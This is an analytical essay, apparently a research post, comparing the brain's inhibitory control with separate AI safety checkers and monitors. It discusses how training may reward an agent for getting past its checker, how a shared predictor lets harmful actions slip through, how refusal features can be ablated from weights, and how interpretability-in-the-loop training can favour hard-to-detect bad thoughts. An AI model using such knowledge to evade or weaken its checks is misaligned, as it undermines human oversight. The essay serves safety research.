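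Developers could let the checker block actions but keep its verdicts out of training. This would remove the direct pressure on the agent to evade the checker, and probably most of the problem. Some indirect pressure would remain, because developers who see many blocks will adjust the agent until there are fewer, and an agent that receives a reason for each block can adapt during a single task. Developers could also keep a second checker that never influences training and use it only to measure how much harm the first one misses.

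### One model as agent and checker

Bengio's longer-term plan seems to drop the separate checker. According to the interview summary, the same model would act as both agent and safeguard, answering a different question in each role. It would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe when acting as the agent, and how likely the action is to cause harm when acting as the safeguard. According to the summary, this avoids an adversarial relationship because an agent trained together with its safeguard cannot trick it as a separately trained agent might.

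This fits the non-adversarial principle well, because if the predictor has no goals of its own, neither role has a reason to deceive the other. But the July 2026 safety case does not cover agents built from the predictor. In the interview, Bengio said he believed similar mathematics could provide the same kind of guarantee for such agents.

Of the four kinds of separation, this design gives up separate weights and training. It keeps separate authority, because ordinary code compares the estimated risk with a limit and can refuse the action regardless of the model's other predictions. The designers could also give the safeguard different information, for instance by withholding the user's goal. LawZero describes Scientist AI as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator", which suggests roles divided within one system more than two systems making independent judgments.

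The safeguard could then miss nearly every serious mistake, because it shares the agent's predictor. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless, the agent will propose using it and the safeguard will approve.

When an agent and its safeguard use the same predictor, choosing between many options makes the predictor's errors more dangerous, even if nothing in the system intends to deceive. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to complete a task, all of them harmful, and the predictor correctly rates 999 as dangerous. An agent that picks the option with the best safety rating will pick the one the predictor got wrong, and the safeguard will let it through. A checker trained differently would probably make different mistakes, so it would have a good chance of stopping that action.

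## Where the comparison with the brain holds and where it fails

A developer who fears that an agent and its checker share blind spots can train the checker differently. Brain regions are less independent because they grow from one genome, learn from the same experiences and depend on the same body. A frontal region can't survive an action that kills the rest of the brain, whereas an AI checker need not depend on the agent's survival. This is one of several differences that affect whether a finding about brains applies to AI.

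| | Brain | Capable model and separate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Regions share one body | Training can give the two different objectives |
| Development | Regions mature together over about two decades | Developers can train each separately, in about a year |
| Change | Learning never fully stops | Developers can freeze the checker |
| Testing | Nobody can rerun the same brain | Exact copies can take thousands of tests |
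| Access | Researchers record a small share of the neurons | Developers can read every activation |
| Timing | Stopping races against the movement | Software can hold the action until the check ends |
| Pressure | Regions learn together for the same body | Training may reward the capable model for getting past the checker |
| Growth | No region gets swapped for a stronger one | A new capable model may far surpass an old checker |

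The time scales and the point about exact copies come from Baldi and Segerie, who compare how societies restrain people with how developers restrain AI. Freezing, copying, reading and waiting give a separate checker advantages that no brain region has, but pressure and growth put it at a disadvantage.

### Restraint depends on coupling to action

The patient EVR reasoned well about the kinds of social problems he handled badly in life, and some of Milner's patients broke a rule they could state. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in language models: a model's internal judgement that an action was forbidden barely affected its preference for that action. They also found that steering a model's choice of action could shift its stated judgement, although the direction of the shift varied with the model and the layer.

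*SEAM* (2026) reports the same problem in agents that operate websites. It pairs harmful tasks with closely matched harmless ones and asks each model to both judge and carry out tasks. Agents that reasoned in writing often connected the relevant facts, recognised the harm and confirmed the action anyway.

Some of the failures, however, were errors of judgement. Without written reasoning, the models answered "stop" to 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also to 38–44% of the harmless ones. Agents also answered "stop" to more of the harmful tasks when the key fact was on the current page (29–45%) than when they had read it several screens earlier in an email (2–14%). With the fact on the page, they confirmed harmful actions 17 to 27 percentage points less often. This pattern is closer to Duncan's goal neglect, in which part of an instruction drops out of a person's working model of the task, than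 to a disconnection between knowing and doing. Better judgement seems to help if the agent has the right fact at hand when it acts.

Researchers disagree about what designers should do. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose putting the rules inside the agent's reasoning. Before each consequential action, their agent consults written rules and then proceeds, corrects itself or asks a person. They compare this step to inhibitory control by the prefrontal cortex. They cite patients who know rules but don't follow them as evidence that storing rules is not enough. But since these patients don't act on the rules they know, they are also a reason not to rely on an agent's stated reasoning.

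Bandara and colleagues also argue that people follow rules they have internalised more reliably than rules enforced by surveillance, which stop working when nobody is watching. This is a weak objection to a checker that examines every action, because the agent never acts unobserved. They acknowledge that a model can give different rulings on the same question, does not remember the rules between sessions and is vulnerable to hostile text. All three are good reasons to add a check outside the agent's reasoning.

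*Parallax* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that training and instructions improve a model's judgements but don't constrain its actions, so the limits have to be in the architecture. An operating system, for example, keeps an ordinary program out of protected memory whatever the program's code contains. This works well for files and passwords, because people can state exactly who may access them. But a gate that decides whether an email is harmful still needs judgement.

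Strengthening the coupling inside a model may take more than a stronger refusal signal. *REINS* (2026) distinguishes weakening the harmful answer a model has begun to form from making a refusal easier to produce, and the two may depend on different features. If a developer only makes refusal easier, the model may still give the harmful answer. Theories in which possible actions compete in the brain would predict something similar.

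The biggest difference from the brain is timing. In a stop-signal experiment, the stop process has to cancel in time a movement that is already on its way, whereas an agent's command can wait for a check. In *DeReAct* (2026), one module proposes a command, and a "Critic" checks its safety, its syntax and the explicit requirements of the task before the command runs. The Critic can be a smaller model, and it does not see the first module's unverified reasoning. Because code holds the command until the check is done, research on fast stopping is of little use to designers of such a system, except where waiting is dangerous, as in a moving car.

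### Explanations need access to causes

Split-brain patients explained their actions even though the hemisphere that was speaking had no information about what caused them. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. The two cases are similar enough that a checker should treat a model's explanation of its own behavior as unverified. *SEAM* gives the same warning about agents' written reasoning.

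But not knowing a cause does not always lead to inventing one. Confabulating patients say "I don't know" when asked what they did on an arbitrary date years ago, so invention probably also requires an available plausible answer. Models also have some access to the causes of their behaviour, as Young's work with hints and Lindsey's work with planted concepts showed.

Baldi and Segerie would like chatbots to justify themselves as robustly as people who explain their decisions with clear arguments. That standard is low, because people readily defended choosing a photograph they had actually rejected. Baldi and Segerie suggest more convincingly that AI systems may be easier to interpret than brains because researchers can run much more controlled experiments on them.

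Researchers have far more access to the inside of an AI model than to a brain. According to Mineault and colleagues, neuroscientists in 2024 could record almost every neuron in the brain only in a roundworm and the zebrafish, and up to about a million neurons at once in mice. AI researchers can record every activation without noise, and can replace the activations for one piece of text with those for another. A checker can therefore look for a cause without asking the model, which nobody could do with P.S. Interpreting the activations is still difficult, because the tools that turn them into sentences also make up details.

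### Restraint and competence overlap

Restraint in the brain seems to share many of its mechanisms with other abilities. People who do well on tests of inhibition tend to be good at controlling their thoughts in general, and observers of leucotomy patients described a loss of initiative as well as tactlessness. The evidence from language models is mixed, since refusal was entangled with moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but easy to separate from it in OLMo-3.

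*The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes another model in which restraint was fairly separate. After safety training, the model refused some questions about particular countries' cultures although its internal activity still favoured an answer. When the researchers removed its refusal direction, it gave that answer. They also copied activations from a question about a country the model would discuss into a question about one it wouldn't. This reversed the decision in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying in the opposite direction reversed it in only 7.

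In Tulu-3-8B, one feature was active for 28.6% of the most affected questions and for less than 0.4% of the others. Disabling a similar feature in a LLaMA model had no reliable effect, so the degree of separation again depends on the model. When restraint is as easy to isolate as it was in Tulu-3-8B, anyone with the weights can probably remove it.

The overlap in the brain is better evidence that a checker has to be competent than that it has to share the capable model's machinery. Evolution may have reused the same tissue to save energy and space in the skull. A developer can instead give the checker its own copy of the general knowledge it needs to recognise harm, and pay for the extra computation.

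*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) illustrates why it is hard to build a safety checker that needs little competence. In its design, a moral module decides which kinds of action are permissible, a decision module chooses the most useful action of those kinds, and a guard tries to block anything else. The guard has to judge whether a particular action is of a permissible kind in the current situation, which can take much of the knowledge needed to choose the action. According to the paper itself, firm guarantees may be difficult or impossible when a neural network helps to make the decisions.

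### A narrow link may be enough

BT, who had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum left, passed every test of communication between his hemispheres. In language models, changing one written word from "ALLOW" to "BLOCK" shifted the preference between actions far more than steering the unwritten judgement did. A gate can work with an even simpler signal because it only has to return yes or no.

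A narrow link can carry the checker's verdict, but the checker may need to take in much more information to reach a good one. The agents in *SEAM* missed dangers because the key fact was a few screens back.

BT's link may not have been narrow by engineering standards either. If the corpus callosum has 200 million fibres and he kept a tenth of them, he had about 20 million. This figure is rough because fibres are not evenly packed, but such a link is far wider than one that carries only a one-word verdict.

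BT's history is the strongest reason not to apply his case to AI. His hemispheres had developed together with a full connection, and they had almost six years to adapt to the narrower one before anyone tested him. Two AI models joined by a narrow interface have not developed together in this way, and if their weights are frozen, they cannot learn to use the link better. Developers could train the pair together, but this would also give the capable model practice at influencing its checker.

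### A separate steering system in the brain

The best biological case for separation concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve as the animal learns. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its reactions and rewards are mostly innate.

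Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, which looks like an expanding dark shape overhead. It connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem needs its own senses for this, because genes cannot specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent birds. The brain therefore has a simple visual system for steering, the superior colliculus, in addition to the visual cortex.

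The steering subsystem also sends rewards to the learning subsystem. According to Byrnes, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek social status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. This raises the puzzle of how people can feel shame in front of an admired colleague when no innate circuit contains the concept of a colleague.

Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the review by Mineault and colleagues, explains them with the example of laughter:

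1. A baby's steering subsystem triggers laughter when it detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling.
2. A Thought Assessor in the learning subsystem receives signals from many learned patterns and tries to predict the laughter. The connections that help it predict correctly grow stronger.
3. Years later, a joke activates some of the same patterns. The Thought Assessor predicts laughter, and this signal lets the steering subsystem respond to an idea that it cannot represent.

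The steering subsystem in Byrnes's scheme has some direct reflexes but mostly shapes what an animal learns to want, whereas a prefrontal brake cancels a particular action within a fraction of a second. Byrnes places the prefrontal cortex in the learning subsystem, so much of its restraint would itself be learned under the steering subsystem's rewards.

The steering subsystem has all four kinds of separation to some degree. It has its own circuits, which evolution shaped more than individual experience did, it has its own senses, and it controls reflexes and rewards. But it understands far less than the system it steers. It cannot examine a plan to defraud a pension fund and can only react to the signals the plan triggers. It is also easy to fool, which is why people can enjoy artificially sweetened drinks.

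### From innate drives to AI design

If Byrnes is right, the most important separate part of an AI system would be the one that sets its rewards during learning. Byrnes thinks the system would need some drives, such as curiosity, to become intelligent, but would not need human social instincts. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but are not motivated by the answers. Developers could therefore build a highly intelligent system with only curiosity and some convenient goal, such as increasing a bank balance. He expects them to do so by default, and thinks the result would be dangerous.

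*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, also by Byrnes, considers two human drives as a starting point for alignment. "Sympathy Reward" makes people want their friends to be happy, and "Approval Reward" makes them want their friends to think well of them. Sympathy alone might lead a powerful AI to keep everyone permanently drugged, but approval could add pride in honesty and in respecting other people's wishes.

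Byrnes worries that human honesty may depend on at least a slim chance of being caught, which a far more powerful AI might not face. But he observes that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. He has not settled the question. In a discussion under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward will not work, and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says there is still no good solution. If honesty does depend on the chance of being caught, an AI with good drives would still need an outside checker.

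Rewarding a learner for its thoughts also trains it against something that reads those thoughts. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that such training partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes accepts the objection but thinks the brain does something similar when it rewards compassion. The example suggests that this kind of training can sometimes work, but it does not show that a language model would respond the same way, especially if the reward also changes the internal representations that the checker reads.

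### Disputes over the two subsystems

Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a mammalian and then a human layer to an ancient reptilian brain. He agrees that the theory is wrong, and points out that early vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. His own division depends on which parts learn from scratch, and both subsystems could be equally old. This answers the evolutionary objection well, but it doesn't show whether the brain divides this way.

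In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly is closer to Byrnes's view, writing in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) that any adequate account of the neocortex must include a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. That supports the half of the theory about how the cortex learns, but a general-purpose cortex could still get its goals from somewhere other than the hypothalamus and brainstem.

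A reader named Jan objected that the visual cortex is organised before an animal has seen anything. Even when researchers keep an animal's eyelids closed, its visual neurons respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes suggested that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina might provide training data before birth. Jan eventually accepted that a program starting from random values might end up functionally similar to the brain, so the dispute may matter less for AI than for neuroscience.

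Marblestone cites as support a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, in which a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many specific instincts there. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and other bodily functions, which could require varied cells too. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects.

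Even a correct theory might be hard to use. Mineault and colleagues call Byrnes's work a valuable synthesis, but list obstacles to discovering what the brain rewards. Different sets of rewards could explain the same data, and human rewards change with context and over time. One of the most promising methods for inferring rewards from behaviour works only on small problems.

Marblestone also says that if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. When a reader asked whether the helpfulness of today's language models was evidence against his concerns, Byrnes replied that it was irrelevant because these models differ too much from the brain-like AI he has in mind. If so, his theory is also a poor guide to building checkers for today's agents, most of which are language models.

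### Bounded alignment

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that natural agents are only ever partly constrained, and that generally intelligent AI will be the same. The creativity, autonomy and lifelong learning that make an agent useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. Developers can hope at most for behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people and trained animals.

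Minai calls safety training applied to a finished model a thin veneer, and would instead teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do. Minai would also build in permanent features that limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous, which sounds rather like a steering subsystem. Minai doubts that monitoring will work on very intelligent agents, because it depends on people anticipating how those agents might fail. This problem is serious for an agent that acts without supervision, but less so for one whose every command must pass a company's check.

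The imperfection of people and animals makes it unsafe to assume perfect alignment in AI, though it does not prove that every intelligent system must be imperfect in the same way. The human level of reliability may still be too low a standard for AI. If 99.9% of consequential decisions are acceptable, a person who makes 100 a year would make an unacceptable one about once a decade. At the same rate, 10,000 copies of an AI agent that each make 100 a day would make 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day, many of them probably the same mistake.

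Reviews of neuroscience for AI safety mostly recommend approaches other than a separate checker. Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight broad proposals, including simulating brains, training AI on brain recordings and interpreting models with neuroscience methods, but copying the brain's system for stopping actions is not among them. They describe many of the proposals as embryonic, and Minai thinks the most detailed simulations would be too difficult to scale up to humans.

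*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) argues that large models would be safer and easier to interpret if they had actions, reusable parts arranged in a hierarchy, and memory for particular events. These additions might also make a model more capable, so they would not necessarily make it safer. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador suggests learning from social instincts and from the way humans have used them to domesticate animals. But those animals were less capable than the people breeding them, which may not be true of future AI.

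Baldi and Segerie describe layers of restraint that include innate empathy, parents, moral principles, other people's scrutiny, laws and the police. Every society adds external restraints to the brain's own inhibitory control, and these may be a better precedent for a separate checker than any mechanism in the brain. The precedent is imperfect because police officers and offenders have roughly similar abilities, and one criminal's discovery does not instantly reach everyone else. Copies of an AI model can share new information, so if one finds a way past the checker, all of them may soon be able to use it.
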